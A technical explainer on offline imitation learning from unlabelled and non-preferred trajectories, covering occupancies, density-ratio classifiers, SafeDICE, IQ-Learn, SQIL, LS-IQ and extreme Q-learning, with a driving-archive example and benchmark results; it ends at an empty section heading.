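# Learning a reward or policy from unlabelled and non-preferred trajectories without an explicit reward function

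## The problem, the data and the basic concepts

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a behaviour from recordings of it. In the classical setting, the agent copies recordings of an expert. Reinforcement learning, another branch, needs no expert, but it does need a reward, a number at every step that measures how well the agent is doing. Since 2023, a handful of papers have studied how an agent can learn without rewards from a large collection of recordings of unknown quality and a small collection known to be bad, often with no recordings known to be good.

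Driving logs are the usual example. Suppose a manufacturer stores logs from its customers' cars and labels the few that end in a crash. Tens of thousands of others are unlabelled. Most of these show competent driving, but some show drivers who ran red lights without crashing. The manufacturer wants a system that drives like the competent customers, but nobody has scored the driving second by second or has the time to sort the unlabelled logs. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) notes that labelled failures accumulate without anyone planning to collect them, as when accident vehicles leave black-box data or chatbot users report toxic replies. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) adds medical records of treatments that ended badly as another example.

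A policy that imitates the whole archive would run red lights about as often as the drivers in it do. Removing the marked crashes hardly helps, because the unmarked bad driving remains. The marked logs are more useful as examples: a learner can use them to find more bad driving in the archive or to avoid driving that way.

### States, returns and occupancies

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might include positions, speeds and the colour of the traffic light, and the action might be a steering angle and a pedal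 position.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends and the rewards are bounded (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ starting in state $s$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterward.

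The reward function exists in the sense that some driving is better than other driving, but the recordings contain only states and actions.

Most of the methods work with occupancies rather than with whole trajectories. The occupancy of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

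The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. The expected return is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, which is linear in the occupancy. Dividing $d^\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers the policy. Choosing a policy is therefore the same problem as choosing an occupancy, as long as some policy could produce that occupancy, which means that the flow of visits into each state has to match the flow out of it.

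The practical attraction is that a dataset also has an occupancy, so that data and policies become objects of one kind. Write $D_N$ for the non-preferred (bad) trajectories, $D_U$ for the unlabelled ones and $D_G$ for the preferred (good) ones where they exist, with occupancies $d_N$, $d_U$ and $d_G$. Jang and colleagues treat the unlabelled data as a mixture,

$$d_U = (1-\eta)\, d_G + \eta\, d_N,$$

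where $\eta$ is the bad share, the fraction of the unlabelled data that is non-preferred. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the notation. SafeDICE uses $\alpha$ for the bad share, while Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, use $\alpha$ for the good share.) The equation is an assumption about the world. It allows two kinds of driving, and an archive with a good deal of mediocre driving in it does not fit.

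### Copying, and copying with weights

All of this happens offline, so the learner has a fixed dataset and may not try out actions. Trial and error would be dangerous in a task like driving, where a half-trained policy might run a red light.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest offline method. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning and fits a policy by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$, so that recorded actions become likely in the states where they occurred. Its well-known weakness is covariate shift. Small errors lead the agent into states that the data hardly cover, where it makes larger errors. One standard remedy is to let the agent act and ask an expert what to do in the states it reaches, but the offline setting rules this out.

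Plain cloning can perform very badly. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called ContraDICE, reports results for cloning on 18 simulated robot datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Cloning a single expert trajectory scored 2.9 on average. Cloning the large unlabelled collection, which contained some expert trajectories among much weaker ones, scored 26.4.

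Weighted behavioural cloning keeps the method and changes how much each recorded action counts:

$$\min_\pi \; -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\big], \qquad w(s,a) \ge 0.$$

Suppose that at an amber light 60 logged drivers brake and 40 accelerate. Plain cloning yields a policy that brakes 60% of the time. If braking has a weight of 1 and accelerating a weight of 0.25, the effective counts become 60 and 10, and the policy brakes about 86% of the time. When rewards are available, a common weight is the advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. Without rewards, the weight must come from another source, and much of the technical work in this field goes into finding one. Weighting can only shift probability among recorded actions, so if every log at some junction shows speeding, no choice of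 weights will reveal the slower alternative.

### Costs, and two meanings of "bad"

Safety problems usually take the form of a constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions $c_i(s,a) \ge 0$ and thresholds $b_i$. The goal becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

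A cost might be 1 for each second above the speed limit, with the threshold setting how much speeding is allowed. Simulated benchmarks include such costs, which researchers use to evaluate the finished policy but never give to the learner.

Within this model, Burnwal and colleagues define a preferred trajectory as one that achieves a high return and satisfies every constraint. A non-preferred trajectory also achieves a high return but breaks a constraint, as when a driver arrives quickly but runs red lights. In the ContraDICE experiments on locomotion tasks, Hoang and colleagues instead took their bad trajectories from policies that acted at random or had only middling skill. Avoiding unskilled behaviour is a different task from avoiding skilled behaviour that breaks constraints, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

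### From a classifier to a density ratio

Several methods need to know how much more often the bad data contain a given state-action pair than the unlabelled data do. That number is a density ratio, $d_N(s,a)/d_U(s,a)$. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing is the obvious approach and a poor one: Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, note that it can be unstable and deteriorates as the number of variables grows. The usual route is to train a classifier $c(s,a)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to tell the two datasets apart by maximising

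$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[\log c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\log(1-c(s,a))].$$

At any single pair, the contribution to this objective is $d_N \log c + d_U \log(1-c)$. Setting its derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $d_N/c = d_U/(1-c)$, and hence

$$c^*(s,a) = \frac{d_N(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)+d_U(s,a)}, \qquad \frac{d_N(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)} = \frac{c^*(s,a)}{1-c^*(s,a)}.$$

If the classifier outputs 0.8 for accelerating at a red light, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the behaviour is four times as frequent in the crash logs as in the whole archive.

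The formula holds when both datasets carry equal weight in training. Pooling a few bad trajectories with many unlabelled ones breaks this condition. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, uses Bayes' theorem to correct for this by multiplying the classifier's odds by the inverse ratio of the class sizes. With 50 bad samples and 5,000 unlabelled ones, the correction factor is 100, so even a low classifier output of 0.2, which corresponds to odds of 0.25, gives a ratio of 25. If the mixture equation above holds, the ratio cannot exceed $1/\eta$, so a true ratio of 25 would mean that the bad share is at most 4%.

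Ratios are sensitive to small changes in the classifier's output at the extremes. Moving the output from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the ratio, from 49 to 99, and a flexible network can easily separate a few memorable trajectories from everything else. The denominator distribution must also have data where the ratio is estimated. Hines and Miles call this requirement overlap, and they warn that it can fail in a finite sample even when it holds in the population, leaving regions with many observations from one distribution and almost none from the other. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara, 2026) describes the same difficulty in particle physics, where a thin reference distribution produces large ratios and makes the classifier harder to train. In the driving archive, if the marked crashes involve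 icy roads and the unmarked logs contain no ice, the classifier will learn to recognise ice.

### What the labels can look like

The methods differ first in which labels they need. Classical imitation uses only good trajectories. DemoDICE and DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning) add an unlabelled collection to a small set of good trajectories and search it for more good ones. T-REX, a preference-based method, starts from trajectories that someone has ranked.

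| Labels available | What the learner holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good only | $D_G$ | Behavioural cloning |
| Good plus unlabelled | small $D_G$, large $D_U$ | DemoDICE, DWBC |
| Bad plus unlabelled | small $D_N$, large $D_U$ | SafeDICE, from Jang and colleagues |
| All three | small $D_G$ and $D_N$, large $D_U$ | ContraDICE, from Hoang and colleagues |
| Ranked pairs | pairs of trajectories, one judged better | T-REX |

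The manufacturer's archive belongs in the third row. Declaring every unlabelled log better than every crash log would move it to the last row, since this produces thousands of ranked pairs without extra labelling. Jang and colleagues object that the unlabelled logs contain bad driving too, so a method trained on these pairs also learns to favour that bad driving. The size of the error depends on the share of unlabelled logs that contain bad driving, which is unknown.

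### Four senses of "without an explicit reward function"

The phrase covers at least four different claims, and a method can satisfy one while failing another.

*Nobody supplies a reward.* The recordings contain no reward numbers for any method in the table, but a method can still learn an explicit reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward from behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise it.

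*Nobody trains a reward network.* Behavioural cloning clearly fits this description because it learns a policy directly from data, without a reward. SafeDICE fits less clearly. It has no network used only to output rewards, but Jang and colleagues compute a quantity from their classifier, call it a preference-based reward and optimise it.

*The reward is implicit in a value function.* The learner trains no separate reward network, only a soft Q-function, which is an action value that includes a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. The reward is then recovered by subtraction, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, where $V$ is the matching soft value. This map from Q-function to reward is the inverse soft Bellman operator.

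*The learner estimates a cost instead of a reward.* Burnwal and colleagues train a network to score how risky each state-action pair is, and leave the reward side to imitation. Their later paper, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), does the same inside a constrained decision process. Neither method uses a reward function, but both learn an explicit function that scores behaviour.

A single method can also cross these boundaries when its settings change. ContraDICE trains a Q-function and pulls the policy toward good data while pushing it away from bad data, with an adjustable weight on the push. Hoang and colleagues observe that when the push and pull have equal weight, the objective reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The reward is then a difference of two log density ratios, which simplifies to $\log(d_G/d_N)$. Whether a method has an "explicit reward" therefore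 depends partly on how its algorithm is written.

### The main answers, and where they part

Five proposals dominate the literature:

- Inverse soft Q-learning, in the form known as IQ-Learn, fits a soft Q-function to good trajectories and reads the reward off it.
- SafeDICE estimates what remains of the unlabelled data after subtracting the bad behaviour, and imitates the remainder.
- UNIQ turns inverse Q-learning around and trains a policy whose occupancy lies as far as possible from that of the bad data.
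- Preference-based methods learn from pairs of trajectories, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory grows with its lead in total reward.
- SafeMIL and OSIL learn a cost from the bad trajectories, then imitate the unlabelled data while keeping that cost low.

They differ on three questions, one of which is whether the recovered reward is the true one. Gammelli and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as ill-posed, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with every logged trajectory but useless.

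Another question is whether bad examples are enough. A crash log is evidence against accelerating at a red light, but it doesn't show whether to brake gently, brake hard or swerve onto the pavement. In *No Experts, No Problem*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) argue for learning from bad and unlabelled data without expert data. The same three researchers and a fourth also wrote the ContraDICE paper, which uses good trajectories as well.

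The remaining dispute is about what the unlabelled trajectories must contain. According to Burnwal and colleagues, preference-based methods work well only if the unlabelled trajectories are safe, and SafeDICE requires each one to be either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. They present OSIL as making no such assumption about safety. However, OSIL does assume that every unlabelled trajectory, safe or unsafe, achieves a high return.

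## Reading a reward off a value function: inverse soft Q-learning

Suppose the manufacturer has a set $D_G$ of good trajectories, logged from professional drivers. Classical inverse reinforcement learning could infer a reward from them, but it is slow because it solves a complete reinforcement learning problem inside another optimisation. Inverse soft Q-learning instead learns a single function, from which short formulas give both the policy and the reward. Researchers later adapted those formulas to archives without good logs.

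### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

It is not enough to ask for a reward under which the professionals are optimal, since the zero reward always qualifies. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the standard repair in 2008. They modelled the demonstrator as maximising reward plus entropy, where the entropy of a policy in state $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

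measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is 0 for a driver who always brakes at amber and 0.69 for one who tosses a coin between braking and accelerating. With the entropy term, each reward has exactly one optimal policy. A reward of zero now explains only the most random driving possible, and professionals do not drive like that.

Write $H(\pi)$ for the average entropy along the policy's own trajectories, discounted like an occupancy. The learning problem becomes

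$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

The last term, $\psi$, is the reward regulariser, a penalty on the size or shape of the reward. The maximisation raises the reward on what the professionals do and lowers it on what other policies do. The minimisation finds the strongest rival policy for the current reward. This step takes most of the computation, because the learner has to train a new driver from scratch each time the reward changes a little.

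Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what this double procedure computes. The policy that comes out of it solves

$$\min_\pi \; \psi^*(d_G - d^\pi) - H(\pi),$$

where $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, a function that here acts as a distance between the two occupancies. Choosing a regulariser therefore amounts to choosing how to measure the gap between the learner's behaviour and the professionals'. If $\psi$ is constant, the learner has to match the professionals' occupancy exactly. That sounds ideal, but it is useless with a finite number of logs. Most state-action pairs never occur in them, and an exact match would forbid the policy from ever visiting those pairs, simply for lack of data.

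Their own method, known as GAIL, uses a regulariser that leads to a classifier. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the resulting distance as

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

which is the classifier objective used for density ratios, except that the second dataset is now the learner's own behaviour. The classifier learns to tell the professionals from the learner, and the learner trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the combined problem as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of difference between distributions, minus an entropy bonus.

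GAIL does not have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, because it alternates between updating its two networks. But each network's target changes whenever the other improves, which makes training unstable. The learner also has to act in the environment to generate the second dataset, so this form of GAIL is not offline.

### The soft Bellman equation

The way past the two competing networks starts from the form of the optimal policy. Take a single state and suppose the learner already knows $Q(s,a)$, the future reward plus entropy that follows each action. It must pick probabilities $q_a$ that maximise

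$$\sum_a q_a\, Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a, \qquad \sum_a q_a = 1.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \mu = 0$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier for the constraint. So $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Substituting this back gives the best attainable value in the state, the soft value:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

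The second formula is the softmax policy. The log-sum-exp in the first is a smoothed maximum, never below the largest Q-value and never above it by more than the log of the number of actions. Since $Q$ itself is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever the action leads,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution for a given reward. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If two candidate Q-functions differ by at most $\Delta$ anywhere, their soft values also differ by at most $\Delta$, so applying the right-hand side of the equation to both leaves them at most $\gamma\Delta$ apart. Repeating this step makes all candidates converge to the same function. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 repetitions shrink the gap about tenfold.

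### Running the equation backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with $r$ and solves for $Q$. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start with $Q$ and solve for $r$. The inverse soft Bellman operator, written $\mathcal{T}^\pi$, does this by subtracting from each Q-value the discounted soft value of the next state, averaged over the states to which the action may lead:

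$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q(s,a) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

When $\pi$ is the softmax policy, $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ has the same value for every action, and $V^\pi$ is just the log-sum-exp.

For a fixed policy the map from Q-functions to rewards is one-to-one. Each $Q$ clearly gives one reward. To see that each reward also comes from only one $Q$, treat all these functions as vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under $\pi$. The operator then reads $r = Q - \gamma P^\pi(Q - \log\pi)$. Subtracting $\log\pi$ from both sides gives

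$$r - \log\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)(Q - \log\pi).$$

Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum $I + \gamma P^\pi + (\gamma P^\pi)^2 + \dots$ converges to the inverse of $I - \gamma P^\pi$. Multiplying by this inverse recovers a unique $Q$ from $r$, so a learner can search over Q-functions instead of rewards without losing or duplicating any candidate. Policies do not correspond one-to-one with rewards, because adding the same number to all Q-values in a state changes the implied rewards but not the softmax policy. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine the reward.

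In a small example with $\gamma = 0.9$, action $a$ in state $s_0$ leads to state $s_1$, and action $b$ ends the episode. In $s_1$, both actions end the episode. The terminal state has value 0.

| State and action | Q | Discounted soft value of what follows | Implied reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, $a$ | 2 | 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18 | 0.82 | 73% |
| $s_0$, $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| $s_1$, first action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
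| $s_1$, second action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

The soft value of $s_1$ is $\log(e^1 + e^0) = 1.31$, of which about 0.73 is expected reward and 0.58 is the entropy bonus for still having a choice. In $s_0$ the policy chooses $a$ 73% of the time because of what it leads to, although the implied reward for $a$ is lower than the one for $b$. Inferring rewards directly from how often drivers choose each action would therefore give the wrong order in $s_0$.

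### The IQ-Learn objective

Substituting $r = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ into the maximum-entropy problem turns it into a problem about $Q$. The terms that involve the learner's own behaviour then simplify:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[Q(s,a) - \gamma V^\pi(s')] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[V^\pi(s) - \gamma V^\pi(s')].$$

Here the entropy has supplied the $-\log\pi$ that turns $Q$ into $V^\pi$. Written out over time, the right-hand side is

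$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty \Big(\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_t)] - \gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_{t+1})]\Big).$$

Each negative term cancels the positive term of the following step, and only the first one survives, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V^\pi(s_0)]$. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[Q(s,a) - \gamma V^\pi(s')] - (1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,V^\pi(s) - \psi(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q).$$

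For any given $Q$, the minimising policy is the softmax policy, so no search over policies remains. Putting it in leaves an objective in $Q$ alone. With a squared penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the rewards of the demonstrated pairs, this is

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[r_Q(s,a)] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{d_G}[r_Q(s,a)^2],$$

where $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. The squared penalty corresponds to measuring the distance between occupancies by the $\chi^2$ divergence. Other choices of $\psi$ give other distances. Garg and colleagues prove that for suitable regularisers the objective is concave in $Q$ and has a single maximum. The proof treats $Q$ as a table with a free entry for every pair, and a neural network gives no such guarantee.

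### What the regulariser contributes

The cancellation over time works for any function of the state and for the occupancy of any policy. Applied to the professionals' own occupancy, it gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[V(s) - \gamma V(s')].$$

Now put this into the first two terms of the objective. The two terms in $V(s')$ cancel, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_G}[Q(s,a) - V(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

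That is the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which behavioural cloning maximises. As Kang explains, without $\psi$ the objective only fits the softmax policy to the demonstrations. It no longer depends on the next state. At this level of theory, only the regulariser distinguishes IQ-Learn from cloning.

The identity holds in the example for the trajectory that takes $a$ from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and ends with the first action there. Its discounted implied reward is 0.82 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.72. Subtracting the soft value of $s_0$, 2.31, gives −0.60, which equals the discounted log-likelihood of the two actions, −0.31 + 0.9 × (−0.31).

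Adding 1 to both Q-values in $s_1$ leaves the policy and the log-likelihood unchanged, but it changes the implied rewards on this trajectory from 0.82 and 1 to −0.08 and 2. The discounted sum of squared rewards rises from 1.57 to 3.61. The penalty therefore distinguishes two Q-functions that are equivalent under cloning, through the link between $s_0$ and its successor.

When the learner has only the demonstrations, the whole method reduces to

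$$\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{d_G}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\,(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2\big].$$

This is cloning plus a term that ties the Q-values in each recorded state to the soft value of the recorded next state. The term only covers transitions in the logs, so if no professional ever skidded, the objective contains nothing about how to recover from a skid.

Random transitions add another difficulty. The penalty should use the average soft value over all possible next states, but each logged transition records only one. Squaring an error computed from that single sample adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$ to the penalty. Because this variance depends on $Q$, minimising the sum is not the same as minimising the intended penalty. Kang proves this for squared Bellman errors in general. The problem disappears when each action has only one possible outcome.

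Some later papers write IQ-Learn's objective without a regulariser. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) does so when introducing the method, before extending it to teams of agents. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which recovers step-by-step rewards from demonstrations, gives a version with no discounting and deterministic transitions. In the single-agent case, both formulas are equivalent to behavioural cloning. They can still be used to read a reward from the fitted Q-function, but the fit itself contains no information about where actions lead.

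### The original experiments

In 2021, Garg and colleagues published the results that made IQ-Learn popular. In offline tests on three small control tasks, they compared it with cloning and three other imitation methods. From one expert trajectory, IQ-Learn reached expert performance on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, and came close on CartPole, where it balances a pole.

The better-known results come from robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, again with one expert trajectory. Here the learner could also interact with the environment. ValueDICE, one of the competing methods, also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially.

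| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Every method did well on Hopper. They differed more on Humanoid, the most complicated of these bodies, where the two older methods made almost no progress and cloning scored only 2,057 even with ten expert trajectories. On Atari games played from the screen image, IQ-Learn used 20 demonstrations and scored 320 on Breakout against the expert's 376, and 807 on Space Invaders against 823. It was further behind on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295.

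Garg and colleagues also tested whether the implied rewards resemble the simulators' real rewards, which were withheld from the learner. The correlations were 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which uses constant rewards. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered nearly the same rewards as classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and ran more than three times faster.

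These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The Hopper figure compares totals over whole episodes, so it shows only that the implied reward ranks good runs above bad ones, not that it is right at each step. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and do not transfer easily to a changed environment.

### Rewards of one and zero

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), published two years before IQ-Learn, uses a much simpler method: it gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own experience a reward of 0, then runs ordinary soft Q-learning on an equal mix of the two. A learner that strays from the demonstrated states gets no reward until it returns to them, which gives it an incentive to return that cloning does not provide.

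There is more theory behind this than the recipe suggests. Write $r$ for the implied reward $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ of a demonstrated step. Cloning with a squared penalty on implied rewards contains the terms $-r + \lambda r^2$, and completing the square gives

$$-r + \lambda r^2 = \lambda\Big(r - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

Minimising the left-hand side is the same as pulling the implied reward of every demonstrated step toward one constant. The rest of the cloning loss telescopes to the soft value of the starting state. SQIL omits this term, and Reddy and colleagues found that SQIL performs better without it.

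Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on a car racing game played from images, in which the learner sometimes started at right angles to the road, a position absent from the demonstrations. From the normal start, cloning was good enough, scoring 698 against SQIL's 704. From the sideways start, SQIL scored 375 and the expert 480, while cloning scored −45 and tended to drive straight into the grass. GAIL failed from both starts, scoring −66 from the normal one and −97 from the sideways one. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training its classifier on images.

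A second set of tests used Lunar Lander, with the craft starting in an unfamiliar position. SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time and cloning 7%. Setting the discount factor to zero, which removes all information about next states, cut SQIL's rate to 41%. Removing the learner's own experience cut it to 12%, so SQIL's advantage over cloning came mostly from practice in the environment, which isn't available offline.

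The constant rewards also lower the average reward for behaving like the expert as the learner improves, because the learner's own expert-like steps enter the data with a reward of 0. The equal mix limits this decline, and Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training error settles. They had no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy.

### What LS-IQ found in the penalty

IQ-Learn's theory applies the squared penalty only to demonstrated pairs. Its code for continuous control also applied the penalty to the learner's pairs, because training was unstable otherwise. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows, by completing the square twice, that with half the penalty on each group, the objective is equivalent to pulling the implied reward toward $1/\lambda$ on demonstrated pairs and toward $-1/\lambda$ on the learner's pairs, apart from an entropy term. With $\lambda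 = 1$ these targets are 1 and −1, so IQ-Learn in practice was close to SQIL with −1 in place of 0.

The change also explains the better stability. For a fixed policy, the best reward under each version of the penalty is

$$r = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(1 - \frac{d^\pi}{d_G}\Big) \;\text{(demonstrated pairs only)}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{d_G - d^\pi}{d_G + d^\pi} \;\text{(both)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, if the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the professionals do, the first formula gives −49.5 and the second gives −0.98. The first has no lower limit, so a few rare pairs can dominate training, while the second always stays between −1 and 1.

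Al-Hafez and colleagues identified another problem with how IQ-Learn handles the end of an episode. It gives the state after the end a value of 0, as in the two-state example. If the learner chooses $b$ in that example and the target reward for its steps is −1, the Q-value of $b$ moves toward −1. A learner that kept going and received −1 at every step forever would have a Q-value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Ending the episode, perhaps by crashing, therefore gets a much higher value than continuing to drive imperfectly. LS-IQ instead treats the end as a state that gives the same reward forever, which lowers the target for $b$ to −10 as well. In a toy navigation task with a forbidden zone that ends the episode, the learner failed to reach the goal reliably with the original treatment and succeeded with the corrected one.

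On simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. The comparison also qualifies the 2021 results of Garg and colleagues, who had used two variants of IQ-Learn on different tasks. When Al-Hafez and colleagues ran both variants on every task, the one without telescoping did badly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas robot, where a fall can end the episode early.

The largest improvement in LS-IQ came from a change with only an intuitive justification. Al-Hafez and colleagues set the Q-values of all demonstrated steps to the maximum possible value, $1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$, instead of estimating them from later steps. They acknowledge that this biases the method toward the expert data. It also makes the Q-function a poor guide to how reward differs between demonstrated steps.

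### Avoiding the log-sum-exp

All these formulas use $V(s) = \log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. The sum is easy to compute with five possible actions, but with continuous actions such as a steering angle and a pedal position, it becomes an integral that can't be computed exactly. The usual substitute is to train a separate policy network that proposes actions. In offline training, that network may propose actions that don't appear in any log, and the Q-values for those actions are guesses.

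Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, found a loss function that estimates the soft value from recorded actions alone. For samples $x$ and an estimate $h$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(x-h)/\beta} - (x-h)/\beta - 1\big].$$

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{(x-h)/\beta}] = 1$, and hence $h = \beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{x/\beta}]$. If the samples are the Q-values of the actions recorded in a state, $h$ is their log-sum-exp, with an average in place of the sum. For two equally common actions with Q-values of 2 and 1, $h$ is 1.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.93 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ moves $h$ toward the maximum, and a large one moves it toward the mean of 1.5.

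The loss comes from assuming that errors in Q-values follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. The same distribution links inverse reinforcement learning to economics. Kang shows that the softmax policy also describes the choices of a person who maximises reward plus private Gumbel noise. Economists have used this model since the 1980s to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

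Because the average runs over recorded actions, the soft value depends on how often the drivers chose each one, and the resulting policy stays close to theirs. This has both benefits and drawbacks when the archive is full of bad driving. Extreme Q-learning is also a method for ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards are supplied. It improved on earlier methods by more than 10 points on the kitchen-robot tasks of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, but those tasks did not test rewards inferred from behaviour. Inverse methods can use it to compute $V$ offline.

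The exponential in the loss can make training unstable. With $\beta = 1$, a sample 10 above the estimate contributes about 22,000 to the loss, whereas a squared error would contribute 100. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this instability by using a series expansion of the loss.

### Work since 2025

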